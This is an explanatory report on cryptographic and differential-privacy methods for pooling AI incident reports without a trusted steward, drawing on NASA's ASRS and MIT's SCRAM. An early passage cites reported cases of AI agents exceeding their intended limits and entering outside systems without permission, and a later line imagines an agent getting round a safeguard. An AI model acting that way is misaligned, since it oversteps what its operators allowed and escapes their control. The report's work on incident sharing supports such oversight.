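# Cryptographic and privacy-preserving alternatives to a trusted data steward for sharing AI incidents

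## What a trusted data steward does and the tools that might replace one

A data steward is a neutral body that organisations trust to receive confidential reports, store and analyse them, and share the lessons. American aviation has had one since 1976. Over roughly the same period, cryptographers and statisticians have developed methods that let several organisations compute a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden, and some hospitals, employers and security teams now use them. AI companies could try either approach, since they have failures to learn from and reasons to hide them.

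The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts any harmful event involving an AI system as an AI incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The fullest record of either is a narrative report, a free-text account of what happened, in what order and why. Different developers can easily run into the same kind of failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent cases at both OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, went past their intended limits and got into outside systems without permission. If one company had seen a similar near miss a few months earlier, the other would have wanted to know about it.

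But no developer gains by being the first to share. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that a developer that shares an incident gets the bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that a developer cannot count on its competitors to share their own incidents in return. Companies are also unsure what liability they take on when they document an incident and pass it to others, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). So each developer would like to read everyone else's reports while keeping its own away from rivals, courts and the press.

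For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government what would most improve AI security. The answers put information and incident sharing second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, observes that developers have detailed logs of their own failures but lack data from across the field. It calls anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That is about right for counts but much less obvious for narrative reports. According to a list that Pustozerova and colleagues drew up with 23 experts, a full description of a compromised agent can include its memory, permissions, tools, code and message history, which are a good part of what the developer wants to protect.

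### The steward's jobs

Writers on AI policy often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as a model, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is one example. ASRS was created because one airline's safety lesson had not reached the others. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia after the crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators then learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but there was no channel for telling pilots at other airlines.

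The FAA funded the new system and asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, a news item from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's reason, which was that its role as regulator and enforcer would discourage people from trusting the programme. ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes each step of the work, which comes to eight jobs.

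| Job | How ASRS does it |
|---|---|
| Receive | Takes reports on paper and online from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others |
| Check | Two analysts screen each report within five working days; staff later check the coding |
| Standardise | Analysts merge several reports of one event into one record and code it to a fixed taxonomy |
| Ask follow-up questions | An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a point |
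| Keep secret | Staff remove identifying details, return the slip bearing the reporter's name and destroy the original report |
| Analyse | Researchers run long studies, and answer urgent government questions in two to ten business days |
| Publish | Records without names go into a public database; a monthly newsletter carries excerpts |
| Warn | Staff send alerts to the organisations able to fix a hazard |

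An analyst can phone a reporter only while ASRS still knows who the reporter is, so for at least a few days the steward must hold the information that the reporter fears will be disclosed.

The steward's jobs also differ in how much human judgment they need. Counting how many coded records mention a confusing taxiway is a calculation whose rule can be written before any reports arrive. Issuing a warning can require someone to read a report and recognise a hazard that a count would miss. In 2023, for example, ASRS sent out a notice about a holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly, because two charts gave different directions for it. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and set a date for correcting it. Cryptographic methods are good at calculations with rules fixed in advance, but they offer little help with recognising such a hazard or making a phone call. They also cannot supply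 the FAA's promise not to fine people or suspend their licences for most inadvertent violations if they report to NASA within ten days.

The reason to replace a steward is that it reads everything. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to two properties of shared information. Whoever receives it can copy it and use it for something else. It also comes in bundles, so a driver's licence that proves the holder's age also reveals their address. A third party that inspects the bundle and passes on only the relevant fact eases these difficulties, but it then knows even more, and somebody must oversee it in turn. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

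A steward for AI incidents would hold the failure records of all the competing developers in one place, where an employee could leak them, a court could demand them, or a dominant funder could pressure the staff over what to publish. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also expect attackers to target the reporting infrastructure. ASRS reduces its exposure by destroying original reports so that they cannot later be stolen or subpoenaed, but this also prevents researchers from returning to them with new questions.

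### The perfectly trusted party

Cryptographers also reason about an idealised steward. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, describe an imaginary outside party that nobody can corrupt. Each participant sends it a private input. It computes a function everyone agreed on beforehand, sends each participant their result, and does nothing else. A participant who tries to snoop learns only their own result, and one who tries to cheat can only choose what input to send.

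No such party exists, so real participants exchange messages under a protocol, a fixed set of instructions. The protocol counts as secure if an attacker can do no more harm to it than an attacker could do in the ideal world. To put that precisely, write *f* for the agreed function, π for the protocol, and *x* and *y* for the inputs of two participants. For every attacker A on the real protocol there must exist an attacker S in the ideal world such that

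IDEAL(f, S; x, y) ≈ REAL(π, A; x, y)

Each side is the joint distribution of what the honest participant and the attacker end up with, and ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two distributions apart, except with negligible probability. S gets only the corrupt participant's result from the ideal party. From that result and the participant's own input, it must produce a convincing transcript of the protocol's messages. If S can always do this, the attacker learns nothing from the real messages that it could not have computed from that input and result.

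Lindell and Pinkas report that secure protocols can meet this definition, strict as it looks, for any computing task that can be divided among several parties. However, if half or more of the participants may be corrupt, an attacker can get its own result and then stop the run before the others get theirs.

For calculation, then, a protocol can replace the steward almost completely. But the ideal party only evaluates *f*. It does not flag that two reports seem to describe the same attack, or that a figure looks odd, unless someone wrote that check into *f* in advance. Choosing *f* is a separate job, and Lindell and Pinkas distinguish how to compute a function without pooling the data from whether the function is safe to compute at all.

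### Input privacy and output privacy

The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) divides participants into input parties, who supply data; computing parties, who process it; and result parties, who receive the answer. Input privacy means that nobody sees another party's raw data or any intermediate values during the computation. Output privacy means that nobody can work out a party's raw data from the published result. Trask and colleagues compare the two to protections for a letter. The envelope provides input privacy by stopping the postal service from reading the letter, and leaving out a sensitive detail so that the recipient cannot deduce it provides output privacy.

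A system can have input privacy without output privacy, or the reverse. Suppose two developers use a flawless protocol to compute the average number of incidents they had last year. The protocol never shows either developer the other's figure, but each can work it out by doubling the average and subtracting its own number. The protocol therefore provides complete input privacy but no output privacy. Now suppose that twenty developers send all their raw reports to a trusted steward, which publishes only a single rounded total. The public can deduce very little about any one developer, but the steward's staff can read every report.

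The output can also leak partial information about the inputs. Lindell and Pinkas give the example of two parties with equally long lists of numbers who learn only the median of the combined list. If that median is lower than every number on the first party's list, the first party knows that all of the second party's numbers are lower than its own. If the lists recorded how many hours each developer took to notice its incidents, the first developer would learn that its rival's slowest detection was faster than its own fastest.

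The UN handbook adds the goal of policy enforcement, which means that data suppliers should have positive control over which computations anyone may run and who gets the results. It also warns that no known technique solves the whole privacy problem, so a working system has to combine several.

### The methods

**Secret sharing**, the simplest of these tools to illustrate, splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Suppose three developers had 3, 0 and 7 incidents and want to learn only the total. They set up three servers, A, B and C, perhaps one at each company, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. The first developer picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, here 41 and 88, and chooses a third so that all three add up to its count. The third number is 74, because 41 + 88 + 74 = 203, which leaves 3. The other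 developers split their counts the same way, and each developer sends one piece to each server.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Hidden count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 41 | 88 | 74 | 3 |
| Second developer | 15 | 62 | 23 | 0 |
| Third developer | 90 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 46 | 55 | 9 | 10 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces the result. The three announcements, 46, 55 and 9, add up to 110, which is 10 modulo 100, the true total. Server A has seen a 41 from the first developer, but that number is random and would have been just as likely if the count had been 0 or 60. Servers A and B can't work out the count even by combining their pieces. These add up to 129, or 29 modulo 100, so a missing piece of 71 would make the count 0, and one of 78 would make it 7. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, since 103 incidents would otherwise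 come out as 3.

**Secure multiparty computation (MPC)** covers protocols that let several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input hidden. Many of them build on secret sharing. Addition is fast, as the example suggests, because each server works alone on its own column. Multiplication, comparison and division require the servers to exchange messages at each step, and ordinary database queries can run up to 10,000 times slower, according to the UN handbook. Auñón, Hurtado-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and utilisation of privacy enhancing technologies*, judge MPC unsuitable for terabyte-sized data or large machine-learning models. MPC provides input privacy but doesn't limit what people can infer from the result, which in the example is the same 10 that a steward would have announced.

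**Homomorphic encryption** provides the same kind of privacy by allowing calculation on encrypted data. With an additive scheme, a server can combine encryptions of 3 and 7 into an encryption of 10, which only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Some schemes support only one operation. Fully homomorphic schemes, which Craig Gentry first described in 2009, support addition and multiplication and therefore, in principle, any calculation. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, whereas MPC needs less computation but many more messages.

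**Private set intersection (PSI)** finds the items that several lists share and hides the rest. Auñón and colleagues note that Apple uses it to compare a user's stored passwords with a list of leaked ones. Security teams might use it to compare indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as an IP address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). PSI gives input privacy for everything outside the overlap, which is the output and is visible to at least one participant. In its basic form, PSI matches only identical items, so it would find no match between two engineers' accounts of the same attack unless both recorded the same trace in the same form.

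**Federated analytics** sends the question to where the data are held and collects only summary answers. It is related to the better-known federated learning, in which, as Auñón and colleagues put it, the model moves to the data. Federated analytics provides only partial input privacy. Raw reports never leave the company, but the coordinator sees each company's answer, and "one incident, in March, involving a payments tool" may be all a rival needs. Secure aggregation fixes this with a protocol, often a small piece of MPC, that lets a server learn the sum of many contributions but no single one. The published sum still needs its own protection.

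**Differential privacy (DP)** supplies that protection, and it is the main tool for output privacy. It is a guarantee, obtained by adding random noise, that one contributor's data barely change the distribution of results. Take two databases D and D′ that differ in one contributor's record, and a noisy procedure M. For every set S of possible results, DP requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

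Epsilon (ε) measures the strength of the privacy guarantee. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a contributor's data as without it, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. Repeated questions weaken the protection, since ten answers at ε = 0.1 each can add up to a total ε of 1. Differential privacy alone provides input privacy only if every contributor adds noise to its own figures before sending them. Otherwise, whoever adds the noise has the true figures.

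Jordan, Fontaine and Hendricks-Sturrup (2022), in *Selecting Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Managing Health Data Use*, warn that DP can obscure outliers, which in medicine are often the cases that matter. The same problem arises with an AI failure that only one developer has seen so far, because hiding whether any single contributor is in the data is nearly the opposite of warning others about that contributor's unusual new incident.

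**A secure enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Developers would send encrypted reports to the enclave, which would decrypt and process them and release only the agreed result. Before sending anything, they can check which program is running through attestation, a signed proof from the hardware. The enclave provides input privacy, but output privacy depends on how the program is written. Because the program works on decrypted data, it can handle tasks that are very slow under encryption, such as processing pages of text. But participants must trust the chip and its maker, and guard against side-channel attacks, which the UN handbook describes as deriving secrets from timings, power use or electromagnetic emissions.

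### Prying, cheating and collusion

How much protection a protocol gives depends on how its participants may misbehave. In the mildest case, which cryptographers call semi-honest, a participant follows every instruction but studies all the data it handles. A malicious participant may break the rules in any way. Between these is the covert participant, which cheats only if it expects to escape notice. Competing companies with reputations to protect may often be of this type.

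The three-server sum keeps the inputs private, but it doesn't protect against a server that gives a false number or drops out. If server C announces 19 instead of 9, the total comes out as 20 and nobody can tell. If server C announces nothing, the total can't be worked out from the other two servers' 46 and 55. Stronger protocols address both problems. Some make each server attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did its sum correctly without revealing the numbers. Others use the scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979, in which any sufficiently large group of servers can recover the result, so losing one server doesn't prevent recovery. According to the UN handbook, a protocol can guarantee private inputs, correct results and delivery to every honest participant all at once only if a majority follows the rules.

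None of these techniques can stop a developer from lying about its own count. The third developer could split up a 0 instead of its 7, then follow the protocol faithfully, and the total would drop to 3. Lindell and Pinkas note that no protocol can prevent participants from swapping their inputs, refusing to take part or quitting early, because a perfectly trusted party could not prevent these acts either. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe partial remedies called input verification, such as cryptographic signatures showing that a figure came from a particular source or falls within certain dates. A signature can show who sent the 0 but not whether seven incidents happened, which a human steward might find out by telephone.

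Collusion, in which participants combine what they know to expose another's data, can happen among the servers or among the developers. If all three servers pool their columns, they can read every count, so three servers controlled by one company are no better than one. If the first and third developers subtract their own counts, 3 and 7, from the published total, they get 0, the second developer's secret count. They don't have to break any rules or intercept any messages, and they could do the same with a total from the perfectly trusted party. With more contributors, more of them would have to collude to expose one count, and noise in the published total would leave them with only an estimate.

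## How MIT's SCRAM platform adds up firms' cyber losses without seeing them

Like AI developers, firms that suffer cyberattacks want to learn from each other without revealing their own failures. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) so that firms could combine data on what attacks cost them and which defences failed, without showing anyone their entries. It is probably the closest precedent for pooling AI incidents, because firms use it to report their own failures to a group that may include rivals.

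### Why firms kept their losses to themselves

Companies fear that news of an attack will hurt their public image and that the details will show competitors how their security works, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechBeacon's *How MIT's SCRAM could break the cyber-attack logjam* that breaches end up in litigation, where the other side may be able to demand whatever the firm has shared. Most firms therefore share only indicators of an attack, and rarely say how the attackers worked or what they took.

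The data that do get out are patchy. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that insurers have detailed figures on insured losses but not on the full economic cost, and that they know little about their customers' defences. Each customer knows its own defences but not how often similar firms get hit. Pollard adds that security vendors report mostly on the kinds of attack they specialise in, and that cyber-insurers gain from making breaches look expensive.

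Trusted third parties had collected this kind of data for years. SCRAM's designers rejected that arrangement because companies often refused to take part when their data might be stolen or accidentally leaked, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. In a lecture, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024), Daniel Weitzner, one of the designers, quotes an earlier finding on critical infrastructure that private firms will not participate candidly without assurances of confidentiality. With SCRAM, no third party holds a copy of the data, but each firm still has its own records, and a court can still demand them.

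Two earlier projects had applied MPC to security data. *SEPIA*, by Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues (2009), used secret sharing to split network statistics among a few servers, which could reveal an alert only if enough networks had reported it. The team tested the software on traffic records from 17 networks during a worldwide Skype outage in 2007. Their main achievement was speed, with one task taking three minutes instead of the two days needed by general-purpose MPC software. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Hogan, Luther and colleagues proposed in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment* that organisations use MPC to pool their attack records and decide which software flaws to patch first. *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography* describes MPC tools that the laboratory later built for the US Department of Homeland Security to compute statistics on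 IP addresses and vulnerabilities.

### How a run works

SCRAM has a central server, a client program at each firm and a network that carries encrypted data between them. A run goes like this:

1. The researchers and the firms agree on a questionnaire in which every answer is a number.
2. Each firm fills in a spreadsheet. Its answers form a vector, a list in which each position has a fixed meaning. Position 40, say, might hold the money lost through failed backups.
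3. The client program encrypts each entry and uploads it.
4. The server adds up the encrypted entries position by position. It gets an encrypted vector of totals, which it cannot read.
5. The server returns the encrypted totals, and every firm applies its own secret key to them. The totals become readable only when all the firms have done this.

ElGamal encryption, a textbook scheme simpler than the one SCRAM uses, shows how the last two steps are possible. Everyone agrees on a base *g* and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Firm *i* picks a secret key s_i and publishes g^(s_i). Multiplying the published values together gives a joint public key h = g^s, where s is the sum of all the secret keys. No firm knows s. To encrypt its number m_i, firm *i* picks a random r_i and sends the pair

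(g^(r_i), g^(m_i) × h^(r_i))

The server multiplies all the first halves together, then all the second halves. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so if M is the total of the firms' numbers and R is the total of their random values, the server ends up with

(g^R, g^M × h^R)

Each firm raises g^R to the power of its own secret key and publishes the result. The product of these results is g^(Rs), which equals h^R. Dividing by it leaves g^M, and anyone can then find M by trying possible totals, as long as M is not too large.

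If one firm withholds its answer, nobody can work out h^R and the total stays locked. Even if the server conspires with all the other firms, they can't decrypt the last firm's entry, although they can work out its number by subtracting their own from any total it helps to unlock. One firm can also block the result for everyone by refusing to cooperate or losing its key. Firms also need to be sure what they are unlocking, because a dishonest server could pass off one firm's encrypted entry as the total. If every firm received all the encrypted entries, it could rule this out by repeating the addition itself.

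### Turning sums into counts and histograms

SCRAM relies mainly on addition, which gives totals. Dividing these by the number of firms or incidents gives averages, but averages can mislead. Suppose three firms had three incidents between them, costing $20,000, $80,000 and $3 million. The average is just over $1 million, which is far from all three.

The questionnaire therefore also contains yes/no questions, for which a firm enters 1 for yes and 0 for no. Reynolds and colleagues call these entries binary flags. Adding up flags gives a count, and flags for several ranges of loss give a rough histogram:

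| | Incidents | Total loss | $5,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | $500,000 to $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 1 | $20,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second firm | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third firm | 2 | $3,080,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decrypted sum | 3 | $3,100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The firms see only the bottom row, but they can tell from it that the three losses differed greatly in size. Flags can also record ratings. A later version of the questionnaire covers 22 controls, which are security measures such as keeping backups or requiring a second proof of identity at login. Each control has four possible ratings, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", so the ratings take up 88 flags.

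In the later version of SCRAM, a firm names up to five controls that failed in each incident, and the loss is split equally among them. A $300,000 loss with three failed controls adds $100,000 to each control's total, even if one failure caused nearly all the damage.

Separate totals also can't show whether firms with weaker defences lose more money, because they don't connect a firm's defences with its losses. The questionnaire could connect them by asking each firm to multiply its security score by its loss and submit the product as another entry. If firms also submitted the squares of both numbers, the analysts could calculate a correlation. The technology blog Educated Guesswork describes a similar trick for computing variance, and warns that such methods require knowing a lot in advance about what to measure.

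### Six firms in 2020

Six large firms took part in SCRAM's first run, according to de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) in *SCRAM*. MIT announced seven firms and 50 incidents, instead of the paper's six and 49, but Reynolds and colleagues, from the same team, also say six firms. The firms had about 50,000 employees on average. The researchers wanted firms with a chief information security officer and enough staff to help design the questions and collect the data internally, so taking part required a fair amount of work.

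The firms entered which of the Center for Internet Security's 171 security measures they had adopted, their losses from attacks over two years, and which measures had failed in each attack. Three kinds of failure each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate over unauthorised ports (the numbered channels through which computers exchange data), and managing activity logs poorly.

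The result for ports is odd because every firm said it blocked unauthorised ones. Weitzner explains in MIT News that even well-understood defences can fail. Help Net Security suggests that some firms may have neglected theirs. Firms may also have rated themselves too generously. The totals fit all three explanations. To choose between them, somebody would have to find the incidents and ask the firms what happened, which SCRAM is designed to prevent.

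The researchers included only six firms and chose them partly for their sophistication, so the results reveal little about industry as a whole. The team called the run a proof of concept and hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, which it thought would be enough to put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing. More contributors would also make it harder to spot a single firm in the totals, which Magrefty (2024) later showed was possible.

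### The municipal run

The team reached that scale with local governments. For *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (2024), Baral, Reynolds and colleagues collected data from 83 municipalities on their defences, incidents, failed controls and financial losses.

Weitzner gives some of the figures in his lecture, where he puts the number of municipalities at 84. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the maturity of their backups at 84 but their incident response at only 21. A municipality with average defences had a 0.016 chance of an incident in a given year, and the average loss was $157,688, which multiply to an expected loss of $2,523 a year. With that chance of an incident, the whole group would have between one and two a year, so the average loss is probably based on a handful of cases.

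The lecture also gives forecasts for municipalities whose defences differ from the average. One with defences 30% weaker should expect to lose $11,980 a year, and one with defences 10% stronger should expect to lose $1,493. These forecasts rely on an assumed relationship between defences and losses. Reynolds and colleagues explain that the team can't see which participant suffered which loss, so it assumes that the largest losses went with the weakest defences, places those losses at 30% below the average, and fits an exponential curve through a few points. They admit that choosing the range involves some art, and say that the tools for calculating real correlations are still under development.

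This affects how far to trust the policy advice. Baral and colleagues recommend that governments focus on security education, incident response, and the municipalities with the weakest defences, where they find each dollar reduces risk the most. The low score for incident response directly supports the advice on that area. But if the team used the same kind of curve here, the advice to start with the weakest municipalities partly reflects the curve's shape, because an exponential curve of this kind is always steepest where defences are weakest.

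### Wrong, false and missing entries

Analysts normally clean a dataset by looking for strange values, but in SCRAM they can't, because they never see individual entries. The software verifies a checksum, a number calculated from the entries, before a firm can upload its data. This kind of check can detect a damaged file but misses wrong entries that look plausible.

If the third firm in the example above typed $30 million instead of $3 million, the total loss would come out as $30.1 million. The flags would reveal the mistake, since one loss in each of the three ranges can't add up to more than $5.55 million. But the analysts wouldn't know which firm had made it, and they might not notice it at all if the firm had also ticked the wrong range.

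Designers can add stricter checks. SEPIA's servers can check that an entry is below an agreed maximum without seeing it, and can disqualify a participant whose entry fails. *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation* (Dekker, 2020) studies range checks because private aggregation protocols usually can't guarantee a correct total. These checks help against absurd values, but a maximum that allows a real $3 million loss also allows an invented one, and a firm that hides its losses by entering zero will pass any range check.

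Hiding a loss can even give a firm an advantage. If it enters zero, it can add its true loss to the announced total to get the correct figure, while the other firms have a total that is too low.

Other firms may not contribute at all. Many of the companies MIT approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before they contributed. Waiting is reasonable for any one company, but if they all waited there would be no first results. *Continuous Measured Improvement* (Baral, 2022) proposed a stronger incentive for municipalities in Massachusetts. The state would sponsor affordable insurance against catastrophic cyber losses for those that committed to good security practices, and would pool data on losses. A municipality would then have a reason to report a loss, because it would want to claim on the insurance. However, the insurer would presumably have to examine the claim, so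 someone outside the municipality would see the details.

A human steward depends on honest reporting too. NASA's analysts can't learn from a near miss that nobody reports, and they can't always tell when a pilot leaves out something embarrassing. Encryption may make firms more honest, since a firm has less reason to play down a loss if nobody will read its entry. But a steward could phone a firm to check a figure of $30 million, or ask a firm that claimed to block its ports how the attackers had got through.

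With SCRAM, only the firm that entered the data can do this kind of checking. After a run, each firm gets a spreadsheet in which it can privately compare its figures with the group's, and it might notice that it typed an extra zero. By then the published total is already wrong, and the firms would have to correct the entry and rerun the computation.

The questionnaire also limits what anyone can learn later. The team has to set the list of controls, the ranges of loss, the period to cover and the rule for dividing a loss among failed controls before the firms enter anything. In a later run with 25 firms, one participant had two incidents, but the results showed a single range of loss for both, which left the analysts unsure how to read the histogram. With the original reports, they could have counted again. The questionnaire also changed between runs, from 171 measures in the first to 22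 controls from White House guidance in the later version, so nobody can compare the two sets of results line by line.

A new kind of failure is even harder to record this way. If an AI agent got around a safeguard in a way nobody had foreseen, its developer could enter a 1 under "other". The rest of the group would learn that one member had a new kind of failure, but not what to look for in their own systems.

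## What the totals from 25 firms revealed and what differential privacy can fix

SCRAM keeps each firm's entries encrypted, but it decrypts exact totals, and exact totals for a small group can reveal information about individual members. The run with 25 firms shows how, because only three of the firms had losses and the team published detailed results.

### Working back from the totals

The firms all belonged to one information-sharing organisation, through which companies in the same sector exchange security warnings. Reynolds and colleagues posted the results in February 2024 but withheld the organisation's name because the results were sensitive. Together the firms had annual revenue of over $23 billion. They rated their 22 controls and entered every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost them more than $5,000. Three firms reported a total of four incidents, which cost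 them $580,000. The participants had expected much more, and several suspected that firms with good defences had been more likely to join.

The team needed to estimate the largest loss for its risk model. It knew from the flags that one firm had lost between $5,000 and $50,000, and that the other two had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000. It subtracted $50,000 from the $580,000 for the small loss, then another $50,000 as the least that one of the other two could have lost. That left $480,000, which the team lowered to $450,000 to allow for the uncertainty. The researchers did not want to expose anyone, but a competitor could do the same subtraction.

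The total and the bands alone put the largest loss between $265,000 and $500,000. The paper also lists the share of the loss attributed to each failed control, which narrows the range.

| Failed control | Share of the losses |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' skills | $325,000 |
| Delivering regular training | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Multi-factor login | $15,000 |
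| The other 17 controls | $0 |

SCRAM splits each loss equally among the controls a firm blames for it, so an incident blamed on three controls can't have cost more than three times the smallest of those controls' totals. This limits an incident's cost to $325,000 if the firm blamed one control, $180,000 for two, $225,000 for three, $300,000 for four and $75,000 for five. No incident can therefore have cost more than $325,000, so the estimate of $450,000 can only be right if it combines two incidents at one firm.

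The figures also show that a firm blamed at least one incident only on its evaluation of employees' skills. If every incident blamed on that evaluation had also been blamed on another control, the losses attributed to the other controls would total at least $325,000, but they total only $255,000. Losses of $325,000, $225,000 and $30,000 would match all the published figures, but so would other sets, so nobody can be sure which is correct.

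A participant can learn more than an outsider. Suppose one of the three firms lost $300,000. It knows the other two lost $280,000 together, and one of them lost between $5,000 and $50,000. The other must therefore have lost between $230,000 and $275,000. By subtracting its own entries from the losses by control, the firm can also learn which of its rivals' defences failed. It doesn't learn the rivals' names, but firms in the same sector may well have heard which firms had large losses.

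Each zero in the table reveals what all 25 firms entered, because losses can't be negative and can only total zero if every firm entered zero. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, discuss the same problem with averages. An average of 0% can arise in only one way, unlike an average of 50%, which can arise in many. These zeros reflected well on the firms, but a finding that no firm had tested its backups would have embarrassed all of them.

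### Magrefty's linear programme

Reynolds and Scheffler, who co-wrote the 25-firm paper, helped supervise a thesis that examined this weakness a few months later. In that thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty built a linear programme, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value an unknown can take under linear constraints. In this kind of attack, the unknowns are the firms' hidden entries and the constraints are the published results.

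A very small version for the 25-firm run would call the three losses *a*, *b* and *c*, in thousands of dollars, and require that

a + b + c = 580, with a and b between 50 and 500, and c between 5 and 50

Without further information, a solver can only narrow *a* to between 50 and 500. If the attacker is the firm that lost $300,000, it can add the constraint *a* = 300, and the solver narrows *b* to between 230 and 275. With a linear programme, an attacker can add dozens of published figures and any outside knowledge without having to find the useful combinations by hand.

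Magrefty found that SCRAM's results reveal sensitive information about individual participants and don't adequately protect privacy. The thesis then set out new guarantees for the platform that draw on differential privacy (DP) and protection against singling out, where an attacker finds a description that fits exactly one participant. Magrefty also concluded that existing remedies are inadequate for small datasets.

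One such remedy is to withhold any figure that comes from too few contributors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this with its tables of jobs and wages, and withholds about 60% of roughly 3.6 million figures as a result (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025, *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*). All the dollar losses in the 25-firm run came from three firms, so a rule requiring at least four contributors with losses would have left no loss figures to publish.

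### How differential privacy sets the noise

DP leaves the figures in place and makes them less exact. It takes enough noise to ensure that changing one record makes no result more than e^ε times as likely. To find the right amount, the designers first work out the query's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that one record could change the answer. They then add a random number from a Laplace distribution, whose density at *x* is

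(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε

The noise density is highest at zero and falls equally on both sides, so the noise is as likely to raise the answer as to lower it. Changing one record moves the true answer by at most Δ, which shifts the density of the noisy answer by the same amount. Because b = Δ/ε, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4b, and the noise is smaller than 3b in magnitude 95% of the time.

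Clark and colleagues stress that designers must calculate sensitivity from the values that could occur, never from those in the actual database. If the SCRAM team had chosen the amount of noise based on the largest actual loss, that amount would have revealed something about the loss. Designers therefore often set a cap in advance and reduce any larger entry to the cap.

A trusted curator could add the noise, but that would bring back the steward. Clark and colleagues note that having each participant randomise its own data takes much more noise. *XYZ Privacy* (2017) describes a compromise in which each participant adds part of the noise and then encrypts its figure. Only the combined figure, which already contains all the noise, can be read.

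### Hiding an incident and hiding a developer

The definition doesn't specify what counts as one record, which could be a single incident or everything one developer reports. Suppose five AI developers had 3, 0, 7, 1 and 2 incidents last year and want to publish the total, 13, at ε = 1. To protect each developer's full set of incidents, they agree to cap each developer's count at 10.

| | Protecting one incident | Protecting one developer |
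|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 14 |
| Where the published total falls 95% of the time | 10 to 16 | −17 to 43 |

Differential privacy gives a usable total when it protects individual incidents, but a nearly worthless one when it protects developers, because the noise is then typically as large as the number it is supposed to protect. The noise depends on the cap and on ε, but not on how many developers take part. If 5,000 organisations contributed with the same average, the total would be 13,000, and a standard deviation of 14 would be an error of about 0.1%.

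Clark and colleagues show the same effect with security updates. Suppose 100 firms each report what fraction of their systems they have updated, and the true average is 0.5. At ε = 1, the published average will usually fall between 0.47 and 0.53, which is accurate enough for most purposes. With only 10 firms, each firm has ten times as much influence on the average, and the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8. The analysts could restore the accuracy by raising ε to 10, but one firm's data could then make a result about 22,000 times as likely. An attacker who knew the other nine firms' figures could then make a very good guess at the tenth. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) points out that with two participants, the noise has to mask a change in half of the data.

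Financial losses are even harder to protect, because one firm can lose far more than another. SCRAM's highest band starts at $5 million. If the designers had capped each firm's losses at that amount, hiding one firm in the 25-firm run at ε = 1 would have required adding noise with a standard deviation of about $7 million to a total of $580,000. Even with a cap of $500,000, the standard deviation would have been about $700,000.

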